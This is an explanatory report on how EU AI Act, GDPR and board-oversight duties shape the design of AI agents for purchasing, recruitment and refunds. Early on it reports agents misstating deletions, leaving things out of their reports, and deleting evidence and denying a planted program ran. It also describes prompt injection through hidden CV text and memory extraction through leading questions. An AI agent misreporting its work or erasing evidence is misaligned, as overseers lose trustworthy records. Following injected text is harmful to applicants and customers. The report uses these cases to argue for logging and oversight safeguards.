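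Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe another agent that reported deleting confidential information when it was still accessible.

Agents' reports also leave out information. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an experiment that asked the same questions about 37 coding tasks of a reviewer with only the agents' reports and one with the full execution record. The share of information the reviewer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower with only the reports.

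The "state after" field should therefore come from the purchasing system, not the model. The system should record it after every action, because the final state alone can mislead. In tests described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents deleted or overwrote the file that showed a planted program had run. Independent file-system logs preserved the evidence and contradicted some agents' denials that the program had run.

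### Telling drift from normal variation

A trace shows what an agent did, but not always why its behaviour changed. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered an average of 200 seals per request in April and 260 in May. The increase could be chance, since the model's output varies from run to run. It could also be drift, a lasting change in the agent's behaviour, caused for instance by something it saved to memory.

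Nannini and colleagues recommend regular, versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules. They warn that "drift and variance become indistinguishable" unless staff can restore and replay a saved state. The snapshot should also identify the model and its settings, since a change to either could also alter the agent's behaviour.

The manufacturer could load the April and May snapshots into a test copy of the system and run the same 20 requests ten times with each, using the same stock figures. If the averages from both snapshots fall between 190 and 210, the requests or stock levels in May probably explain the larger orders. If April's averages fall between 190 and 210 and May's between 250 and 270, something in the agent has changed.

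Staff can then swap one part at a time. If April's tools and rules combined with May's memory still produce orders of about 260 seals, the memory is the likely cause. Staff might find a note in it, saved from a supplier's email, that recommends larger orders.

Nannini and colleagues also advise providers to set limits on drift and reassess the system when it exceeds them, partly because a large enough change may count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. The replay works only while the old model is still available. If its developer has withdrawn the April version, the company can compare the old and new memory, tools and rules, but it can't rule out the new model as the cause.

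## Design duties under the EU AI Act

The manufacturer logs its purchasing agent's actions so that it can find mistakes. A company that screens job applicants with an agent has the same reason to keep logs, and the EU AI Act will soon require them. The Act's strictest design duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its use.

### Use and role

The Act applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every part of this definition, although the Act does not define "agent". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, added the words "Agentic AI" to an annex, where they appear only in a list of codes for the kinds of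 system that an outside assessor is qualified to check.

A company that buys a recruitment agent is its deployer, and the seller is usually its provider. A company that builds one for its own use is both. Most agents run on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer has separate duties, and the agent's provider must account for the model's known limitations.

These roles can change. Suppose a company buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. The seller must then supply documentation and technical help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A buyer that checks for such a clause before using the assistant on applications will know whether to expect this help.

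The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products that need a third-party safety assessment, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Ordering pump seals falls under neither category, so the Act imposes only light duties on the use of the purchasing agent. The manufacturer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and Article 50 requires that people who deal directly with an AI system know that they are doing so. Nannini and colleagues extend this requirement to people who receive an agent's emails. On that reading, the order confirmation should mention that an AI agent placed the order.

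The two sample purchasing rules that Besanson attributes to the Act would need other sources here, because the requirements behind them apply only to high-risk systems. The agent could become high-risk if it took on other work. For example, if it also rated buyers' performance by how quickly they cleared held orders, it would fall under the employment uses in Annex III.

Annex III also covers recruitment, including screening and ranking applicants. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their personal data, for instance to predict their performance at work. An agent that scores applicants does this, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

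An agent that only finds free times for interviews recruiters have already approved probably qualifies for the exemption from high-risk classification. Its provider must still document the assessment that the agent is exempt and register the system. Nannini and colleagues would classify the agent as high-risk if it scheduled interviews according to applicants' attributes.

### New dates

Older guides give 2 August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus changed this just in time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and set these dates:

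| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In April, while legislators were still negotiating, Nannini and colleagues correctly predicted both dates, but their advice to keep August 2026 as the planning deadline is now outdated.

Systems already in use get more time. If a provider lawfully puts a recruitment agent into service in March 2027, it can keep supplying the same type and model after December without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Agents change often, though, and a new model or set of tools might end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

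### From duties to design decisions

The recruitment agent described earlier invited 30% of men and 20% of women to interview because it rarely chose people with long career breaks. The table lists design decisions its provider and deployer could make to meet six of the Act's main duties. Other decisions could also meet these duties.

| Duty | Who must act | Design decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
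| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Code removes employment dates before the model reads an application | List of risks; test results compared with limits set in advance |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Software outside the model records each score, decision and version | Past decisions that an auditor can reconstruct |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Recruiters read the application before seeing the score, and can reverse a decision or stop the agent | Results of planted errors and stop drills |
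| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | A model without tools reads each CV and fills in fixed fields; the agent cannot export files | Error rates, permission settings and attack tests |
| Use and supervision (Article 26) | Deployer | Named recruiters review decisions and know when to suspend the agent | Training records, monitoring reports and logs |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Customers' systems report invitation rates by group and agent version | Regular reviews and records of corrections |

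The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own compliance, because among Annex III uses only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The provider still needs evidence of compliance because a national authority can ask for it later.

Article 9, on risk management, requires both built-in measures and checks on results. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand.

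A built-in measure can remove employment dates, but a cover letter may still mention a career break. The provider could take 200 past applications, add a two-year break to a copy of each, and check whether the agent invites fewer people from the altered set. It could also compare overall invitation rates for men and women to find gaps that nobody suspected. If the agent invites about 26% of applicants, a test with 1,640 men and 1,640 women would measure the gap to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap, so the provider has to choose a limit and justify it.

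Testing for bias based on ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive data. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process this data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where "strictly necessary". Nannini and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that would have lowered this standard to "necessary".

**Logging.** Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 12 does not specify most of the fields a log must contain. The system must automatically record events that help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

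Six months may be too short. A gap as large as the one in the example takes about 300 applications to detect. A company that receives 20 applications a month would need 15 months of data, so it should keep at least the totals for longer.

Nannini and colleagues want logs to show why an agent chose one tool over another, and they say that no current agent framework produces records that satisfy Article 12. This is a strict reading of the article, which requires records of relevant events but doesn't mention the model's reasons.

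Article 14 requires **human oversight**. The design must let people understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and bring it to a stop in a "safe state". For the recruitment agent, a safe state could mean that pending rejections stay unsent and unfinished applications return to a recruiter. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

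*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight of agents requires a recorded decision to allow, deny or escalate each consequential action. It gives the example of an agent that reads, exports and then deletes data. Each step may look harmless alone, but the sequence is typical of data theft. Remy Wehrung replied that a company should first have to justify giving one agent all three permissions. Both suggestions are sensible, although Article 14 states neither. The post also treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, but the article governs how providers design the system.

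**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The provider must declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also make the agent resilient to errors and attacks, such as hidden text in a CV that tells the model to rank the applicant first.

Agents that keep learning also need protection against feedback loops. If the recruitment agent learns only from the job performance of people it invited, it may never receive data showing that it was wrong to reject the others. The provider could ask recruiters to interview a few applicants whom the agent would have rejected, and include their results in the training data.

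As the deployer, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it uses the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent and suspend its use if the employer has reason to think the agent may present a risk as defined in the Act.

If the gap between men and women in the employer's figures amounts to unlawful discrimination, the employer may have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. This is because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

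**Post-market monitoring.** A provider can find patterns that no single customer could. An employer with 50 applications can't distinguish a gap of ten percentage points between men's and women's invitation rates from chance, but a provider with 40 such customers has 2,000 applications. The provider should compare men and women within each customer's data before combining the results, because employers may differ in their applicants and invitation rates. Article 9 requires the provider to update its risk assessment with what it learns.

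### Does Article 15 require limits outside the model?

Nannini and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enforce prohibitions on an agent's actions in the interface between the model and its tools. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is such an attempt, and injected text can defeat a prompt that forbids an action. An agent that summarises email, for instance, should therefore have an interface that can read messages but can't send or delete them. Nannini and colleagues cite Article 15(4) for this argument, but the cybersecurity requirement is in Article 15(5).

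On this reading, the recruitment agent could do only what the recruiter using it was allowed to do. It would need separate permission for each type of action and would lose some permissions after reading an applicant's text. Its logs would have to distinguish the recruiter's actions from the agent's.

This is Nannini and colleagues' interpretation of the Act, which does not state the rule itself. They infer what a technical standard would have to contain from the Act's general requirements. But they report that the draft cybersecurity standard uses the read-only email agent as an example, which suggests that the standard may support their view.

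The wording of Article 15 leaves providers more choice. It requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and technical solutions suited to the circumstances and risks, but doesn't mention permissions. For attacks specific to AI, it lists detection and response alongside prevention. Article 14 likewise allows oversight measures built in by the provider, carried out by the deployer, or both. A provider could argue that its recruitment agent only drafts a shortlist, that a classifier screens CVs for injected instructions, and that a recruiter still reads every application.

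High-risk systems can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices. A system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting Article 15's, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Nannini and colleagues warn that the general standards under the Cyber Resilience Act don't address prompt injection.

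Other parts of the AI Act narrow the provider's choice. Article 8 requires providers to consider the state of the art, and Article 9 gives priority to feasible design measures. Withholding an unnecessary permission to export files takes little effort, so a provider would find it hard to justify relying on the prompt alone.

Permission limits would not stop hidden text in a CV from raising an applicant's score, so the provider would also need tests and human checks to satisfy Article 15.

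### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Such a change calls for a new assessment, and a deployer who makes one becomes the provider. For the recruitment agent, the definition might apply as follows:

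| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent uses a different PDF reader from its documented list of tools | No, if the original assessment covered the list |
| The provider installs a newer model under a test plan from the original assessment | Probably not, if the new model passes |
| A customer adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably, and the customer may become the provider |
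| The agent saves notes on recruiters' choices and starts to favour recent graduates | Possibly, if the assessment did not anticipate this and it affects compliance |

Gradual drift, as with the saved notes, is the hardest to judge, because nobody decides to change the agent and the change has no clear date. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully enter the EU market. If the provider can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, it can't show that the agent meets the requirements for logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. In April, Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion "the current legal position", but the requirements won't apply to recruitment agents until December 2027.

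The Act's text partly supports the claim. Article 12 requires logs that help identify a substantial modification, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. However, the Act doesn't mention drift or require the provider to trace every change to its cause. A provider could have the agent score the same 500 test applications every week and compare the results with those from the original assessment. This might show that the agent remains within its assessed range even if nobody can explain each small variation. The claim is therefore most convincing for drift that the provider can't detect.

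Providers can also prevent much of the drift by fixing the model version and having the agent start each application with an empty memory. A short, fixed list of tools makes testing easier. Nannini and colleagues point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* different sequences. Ten tools over six steps allow a million sequences, too many to test fully, but four tools over three steps allow only 64.

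A fixed list of tools also avoids a contractual problem. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools built into it, except for most free and open-source tools. The provider can't sign such an agreement in advance if the agent finds new tools while running.

### Standards and guidance

Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, the draft standard on quality management had completed public consultation, but the drafts on risk management, logging and oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data and bias had not yet reached that stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.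 In July, the European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not create the same presumption. Nannini and colleagues explain that the standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to other people. They also expect the European standards to leave gaps for agents that delegate to one another, build up memory across sessions or find new tools by themselves. Providers will need to write their own specifications to cover those gaps.

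There was also little official guidance on agents in April. The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps to enforce the Act, had published none specifically about agents and called its views "only preliminary". The Commission had missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, though Tech Jacks Solutions later referred to draft guidelines. The Act also requires guidance on substantial modification but sets no date. Guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment agents begin.

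## Design duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, it covers any company's agent that handles information about identifiable people. The purchasing agent handles only a little of this information, such as the names and email addresses of suppliers' staff, while an agent that deals with customers handles far more.

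Suppose an online shop uses an agent to settle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up past orders and decides whether to grant the refund. The shop decides why and how personal data is processed, so it is the controller under the GDPR and is responsible for what the agent does with that data.

### Data protection by design

Article 25 requires the controller to put the GDPR's principles into effect through technical and organisational measures, both when choosing a system and while using it. By default, the system may process only the personal data that each purpose requires. This limits how much data the system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Article 25 affects an agent's architecture more directly than any other article does, because developers set all four limits when they build the agent's tools, memory and logs.

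A prompt that tells the refund agent to ignore irrelevant orders doesn't change the default, because those orders still reach the model. A lookup tool that never returns them does. Article 25 doesn't prescribe particular tools, and it lets the controller weigh cost, risk and the state of the art. The shop might choose these measures:

| GDPR duty | Tools | Memory | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) | Order lookup works only while a refund request is open | The marketing agent can't read notes on refunds | Nobody uses them to profile customers |
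| Minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) | Lookup returns the disputed order only | Stores product faults without customers' names | Record the result of each rule, not every message in full |
| Security (Article 32) | Lookup takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model | A customer's text can't enter memory that other cases use | The agent can't read or change them |
| Accountability (Article 5(2)) | A list gives the reason for each permission | Each entry has a source and a deletion date | Show who or what decided each claim |

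The identity check matters because a customer can write anything in a message. If someone asks the agent for another person's order, the model may request it from the tool, but the check will show that the order belongs to a different account.

The shop may have a good reason to look beyond the disputed order, such as spotting people who repeatedly claim that parcels never arrived. Even then, the agent doesn't need the full history. A tool could return only "three such claims in 12 months". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives a similar example. An agent that has to find out whether an employee is on a guest list could ask the organiser instead of downloading the list.

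The authority also applies data minimisation to each step of a task. A program that checks the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name, and the program that sends the email doesn't need to analyse its text. A model that checks whether a photo shows a cracked screen doesn't need the customer's address.

*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says an organisation shouldn't give an agent information just because it might be useful later, and compares this limit to least privilege. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about this, and some developers would rather give an agent broad access from the start because more context can improve its work. The ICO also warns against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. For example, "customer service" would justify almost any lookup. With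 a narrower purpose, such as "deciding this refund request", a developer can test whether the agent needs a given piece of information.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The Spanish authority doesn't think using an agent always triggers this duty, because the risk depends on the task. An agent that scores every customer for fraud and refuses refunds on that basis probably needs an assessment, while one that only checks whether a parcel came back within 30 days probably doesn't.

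The assessment should cover effects that are certain to happen as well as those that might. If the shop records every conversation, it intrudes on customers' privacy even if the recordings never leak. The authority calls this a "critical impact", which the shop has to justify as proportionate. Encryption reduces the risk of a leak, but the shop still has to show that it needs the recordings.

### Who is responsible for each data flow

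An agent processing a single refund can involve several companies. To work out their roles, the Spanish authority suggests imagining that an employee or an outside firm did the same job by hand. This avoids what it calls "technological fog", where people mistake an ordinary relationship for a new one because of the word "agent".

If the refund agent looks up a courier's public holiday schedule and the courier can't link the query to anyone, the courier has no data protection role. If the agent sends a customer's message to an outside language model, the model's provider is normally a processor, meaning it handles personal data on the controller's behalf. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is normally a processor too. A bank that receives the refund instruction is usually a controller in its own right.

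The guidance tells the controller to map these flows and record the role of each outside party. The map can reveal uses of data that the shop never intended. For example, if the model's provider keeps customers' messages to train new models, it is using them for another purpose, which needs its own justification. The provider may change its terms, so the authority wants controllers to review those terms throughout the system's life.

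The UK regulator also insists that organisations remain responsible, however autonomous the agent, but it lists how to divide roles along the supply chain as a new difficulty. The Spanish guidance goes further and works through typical cases.

### Separate and erasable memory

An agent's memory can hold personal data long after a task ends. The Spanish authority separates working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from the logs that people use to supervise it. It then divides working memory by who needs it. For the shop, the divisions might be:

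- Refund rules that every agent in the company can read.
- Known faults in each product, which only the refund agent can read.
- The messages and photos for one claim, available only while staff or the agent are handling that claim.
- An employee's preferences, such as the language of summaries, which must not affect decisions.

At the other extreme, a company could put everything in one store and let the agent choose what to retrieve. The authority illustrates the danger with a customer service agent that remembers past complaints along with the customers' details. Another customer might extract this information through a series of harmless-looking questions. Someone could ask how the shop settled its last claim about the same headphones, then ask when that was and which city the buyer lived in.

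The UK regulator warns that one inaccurate entry in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. For example, the refund agent might wrongly note that a customer has made three false claims, then refuse that customer's next two requests. Correcting the note doesn't reverse those refusals. The shop needs to know which decisions relied on the note, so the record of each decision should list the memory entries that the agent read.

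People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, ask for it to be erased. The Spanish authority wants agents to support these rights from the design stage. If an agent merges 50 customers' complaints into one summary, it may be impossible to remove one person's part. Storing each complaint separately and keeping only a count of product faults avoids this problem.

The authority recommends strict deletion dates for each category of data and an option to switch off long-term memory for risky tasks. It notes that switching memory off differs from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored, because the prompt leaves the data in place.

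### How cautious regulators want companies to be

The Spanish authority adopts the Rule of Two, which Meta proposed as a security test, as a minimum requirement for agents. The refund agent fails this test because it reads text from strangers, has access to personal data and can pay out money.

The shop has two practical ways to comply. It can have a person approve each action, or it can keep free text away from the agent. In the second design, customers choose a reason from a menu, such as "damaged" or "wrong item", and the agent combines that choice with the delivery record. Customers with unusual problems write to a person instead.

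Read literally, the Spanish version bars an agent that combines untrusted input with sensitive data from taking any unsupervised action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. That would include an €8 refund. The authority describes the rule as a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and the whole guidance as an introductory study, so breaking the rule is not automatically a breach of the GDPR. But a shop that broke it would need a good explanation of why its security was still appropriate under Article 32.

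The authority adds that, even if the test is passed, the data behind a decision about a person should be complete, current and free of bias, and the agent must still respect data minimisation and the limits on automated decisions.

The UK report, published on 8 January 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), sets no comparable threshold, and Inside Privacy points out that it explicitly isn't guidance. It also concerns UK law, where a 2025 act relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions, according to the law firm Howes Percival. A shop with customers in the UK and the EU can't assume that a design acceptable in the UK meets the EU's rules. Still, the ICO reaches much the same conclusion about architecture. One of its key findings is that an agent's design affects how data protection law applies.

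The Dutch data protection authority issued a blunter warning about agents such as OpenClaw on 12 February, according to an official reply in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can access emails, files and online accounts without prior approval. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the authority called it a "Trojan horse" and urged people and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems.

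The Spanish authority, by contrast, warns against rejecting agents irrationally as well as accepting them uncritically. The two positions are compatible because a refund agent with a few narrow tools is very different from a general assistant that can open everything on a laptop. Staff who set up agents on their own are a practical problem for both. If a customer-service employee connects OpenClaw to the shop's inbox, the limits on the refund agent no longer protect the customers whose messages are in that inbox.

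### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

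Article 22 covers only some refund decisions. Refusing an €8 goodwill payment rarely has a significant effect, but refusing to refund a faulty €900 laptop is more likely to, because the customer may have a legal right to the money. The case for applying Article 22 is stronger still if the agent also closes the account of anyone it flags for suspected fraud. The Spanish authority asks whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have lasting effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

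In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made Article 22 harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for information about her data, it cited trade secrecy and explained the scoring only in outline. SCHUFA argued that it just supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

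The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted, people would lose protection, because the bank usually couldn't explain how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people don't have to object before it applies.

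If the shop buys a fraud score from another company and its staff refuse almost every claim that scores above 80, the score may count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, even though an employee clicks "refuse". An agent's recommendation within a single company differs slightly, because the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. But it raises the same question of whether the person does more than confirm the result.

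### When approval is only a formality

A company that adds an approval step to protect its money may miss the decisions that matter under Article 22. For example, if a shop requires a person to approve refunds above €100, its AI agent can still refuse claims without human review. To protect customers, the shop needs people to review the refusals. If the agent handles 1,000 claims a week and proposes to refuse 150, reviewing those refusals at six minutes each takes 15 hours.

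The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Spanish guidance lists what to examine when judging whether involvement is effective. For the refund agent, the difference might look like this:

| What to examine | Effective review | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can grant a refund against the agent's advice | The reviewer can only send the claim back to the agent |
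| Training | The reviewer knows the refund rules and the agent's usual mistakes | The reviewer knows which button to press |
| Independence | Nobody rewards refusals | A bonus depends on keeping refunds low |
| Information | The screen shows the customer's message, the photo and the order | The screen shows a score and a recommendation |
| Time | The reviewer can ask the customer a question | The reviewer has 20 seconds per claim |

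Even a reviewer with all of this may approve out of habit, as Claude Code users often did with permission prompts. The authority therefore wants regular audits of human supervision.

For such an audit, the shop could take 200 claims that the agent recommends refusing and hide the recommendation from the reviewers for a random half. If they refuse 97 of the 100 claims where they see the recommendation but only 70 of the other 100, the recommendation is probably changing the result in about a quarter of cases. The reviewers then need better information or more time, or should form their own view before seeing the recommendation.

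Design can make a reviewer fairer as well as more attentive. The Spanish authority suggests hiding details that could bias the person who makes the final decision, so the shop could leave out the customer's name and photograph. The authority also warns controllers against shifting responsibility for a badly designed system onto the human supervisor. The AI Act's oversight duty would not apply here, because an ordinary refund agent isn't a high-risk system.

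### Detailed traces and minimisation

An auditor wants a full record of each decision, but data minimisation requires the shop to keep no more personal data than it needs. The Spanish guidance recommends logging the information that each reasoning step processes, and even the settings needed to repeat a decision. It also tells controllers to record only what traceability and security require, and warns that logging can become excessive surveillance of employees.

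Agents make this conflict worse because they send the same text to the model repeatedly. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that a blood pressure monitor arrived broken and mentions a heart condition, which the shop didn't need to know about. If the agent includes that message in eight calls to the model, a log of every prompt will contain eight copies of the health data. The model's provider will hold eight more if it also keeps the prompts.

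The authority points out that a model shared by several tasks can accumulate data from all of them in its logs. It recommends that shared components record only where a request came from and what type it was, while the controller keeps the content in a separate log for each task. The shop can combine this with other measures:

| Option | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record references, such as an order number and its version | Avoids copying the order into every entry | The shop must preserve old versions of the order |
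| Record rule results, such as "returned within 30 days: yes" | Lets an auditor check the rule without the conversation | The auditor can't investigate questions that nobody anticipated |
| Replace names with codes and store the key separately | Limits what most readers of the log can learn | Coded data are still personal data for the shop, which holds the key |
| Encrypt each claim with its own key | Deleting the key makes the content unreadable | Every copy of the key has to go, including backups |
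| Set different deletion dates | Removes messages sooner than decisions | Staff can't replay an old case in full |

A short record might state that claim 4471 was for a monitor delivered 12 days earlier, that the limit was 30 days, that the model classified the photo as showing damage, and that version 6 of the rules allowed an €80 refund. An auditor could use this record alone to recheck whether the claim was within the time limit, but not whether the photo showed damage.

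The shop could therefore keep evidence for different periods depending on whether it granted the refund. Customers rarely contest a refund they have received, so the shop could delete the messages and photos from those cases after 30 days. It might keep the evidence for refusals until the customer can no longer bring a claim, since the GDPR allows a controller to retain data that it needs for legal claims. It would also keep totals that don't identify anyone, to check for unfair patterns across both groups.

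A hash, the fingerprint that protects a log from tampering, isn't automatically anonymous. Someone who knows that a field contains a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop keeps that value secret and deletes it along with the data.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU has not adopted the GDPR changes in the Digital Omnibus, which are in a separate proposal from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 17 November, Turki (2026) still described the changes as planned in an article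 for netzpolitik.org.

A dispute over the definition of personal data directly affects logs. The European Commission proposed that data which could identify someone would not always count as personal. Under that change, a company might have argued that a supplier holding coded traces without the key had no GDPR duties for them. White reports that the member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition. Their version would also clarify the rules on pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes), according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

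The Commission also proposed to widen Article 22's contract exception, so that a company could use it even if a person could have made the decision. Until a final text takes effect, the shop should design its refund agent for the current rules.

### Lawfulness and fairness

The shop also needs a lawful basis for using the data, which no permission setting can provide. The Spanish authority sees no need for a new basis if the agent only does what an employee did before with the same data. A new fraud score, however, is additional processing. If the shop relies on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, it has to show that the score is necessary and that customers' interests don't outweigh its own. People have to make that assessment, although a policy gate can confine the score to refund decisions.

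A well-designed system can still produce an unfair result. Suppose the agent can offer goodwill payments to customers with no legal right to a refund, and it pays 45% of those who write fluently but 30% of those who write in a second language. This could happen even if every lookup is necessary, every log complete and every memory entry accurate. The UK regulator describes unfair processing as unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned, and code can't measure that directly.

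Replacing the free-text message with a menu might narrow the gap. The shop would still have to decide whether goodwill payments should go to loyal customers, to those who lost the most or to everyone with the same problem.

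## How boards and legal teams turn accountability into design decisions

A policy gate can't determine which of the shop's customers deserve a goodwill payment, so someone with the authority to decide must do so first. In a company, this authority starts with the board of directors. The board delegates most of it to managers, who may pass some of it on to an agent. The directors must still oversee what they have delegated, although courts rarely hold them liable when oversight fails.

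### What directors answer for

About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about the company's most important risks, and must then monitor it. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on a blog about directors' liability, argues that the duty covers AI once a company uses it to manage material risks.

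Shareholders who sue under Caremark must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Chancellor Allen, who decided the original case, as calling such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

On 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this standard to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug had blown off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, because Boeing workers had removed four bolts for a repair without recording the removal and never put them back. Shareholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the claims. She treated the routine board reports, which filled 95 pages of the complaint, as signs that the directors were doing their job. To count as a red flag, a warning must be so clear that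 ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must concern something similar to what later went wrong.

Under the ruling, directors have wide discretion over business risk, but they may not knowingly cause the company to break the law. If a purchasing agent wastes €49,000 on unneeded seals, that is a business risk. Directors who learned that their recruitment agent was unlawfully rejecting women and did nothing would be in a much weaker position.

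A board can meet the Caremark standard while a risk remains uncontrolled. Boeing's board had read that employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that two years of work on the problem had brought no meaningful improvement. The court saw no red flag because management was working on the problem. A company that designed its agent controls only to protect its directors could therefore end up with controls that don't work.

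Some oversight claims do survive a motion to dismiss. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the company pointed to its compliance with food regulations. The court let the case proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). By the same reasoning, a working policy gate in the purchasing department is not evidence that the board oversees the agent. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) describes oversight claims that survived in September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes another from January.

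EU law puts some duties on boards directly. Under Article 20 of the cybersecurity directive NIS2, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, the management bodies of organisations classed as "essential" or "important" must approve the measures against cyber risk, oversee their implementation and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for infringements. NIS2 covers many medium-sized and large machinery makers, so it may cover the manufacturer. If it does, the manufacturer's board would have to approve the security measures around its agent.

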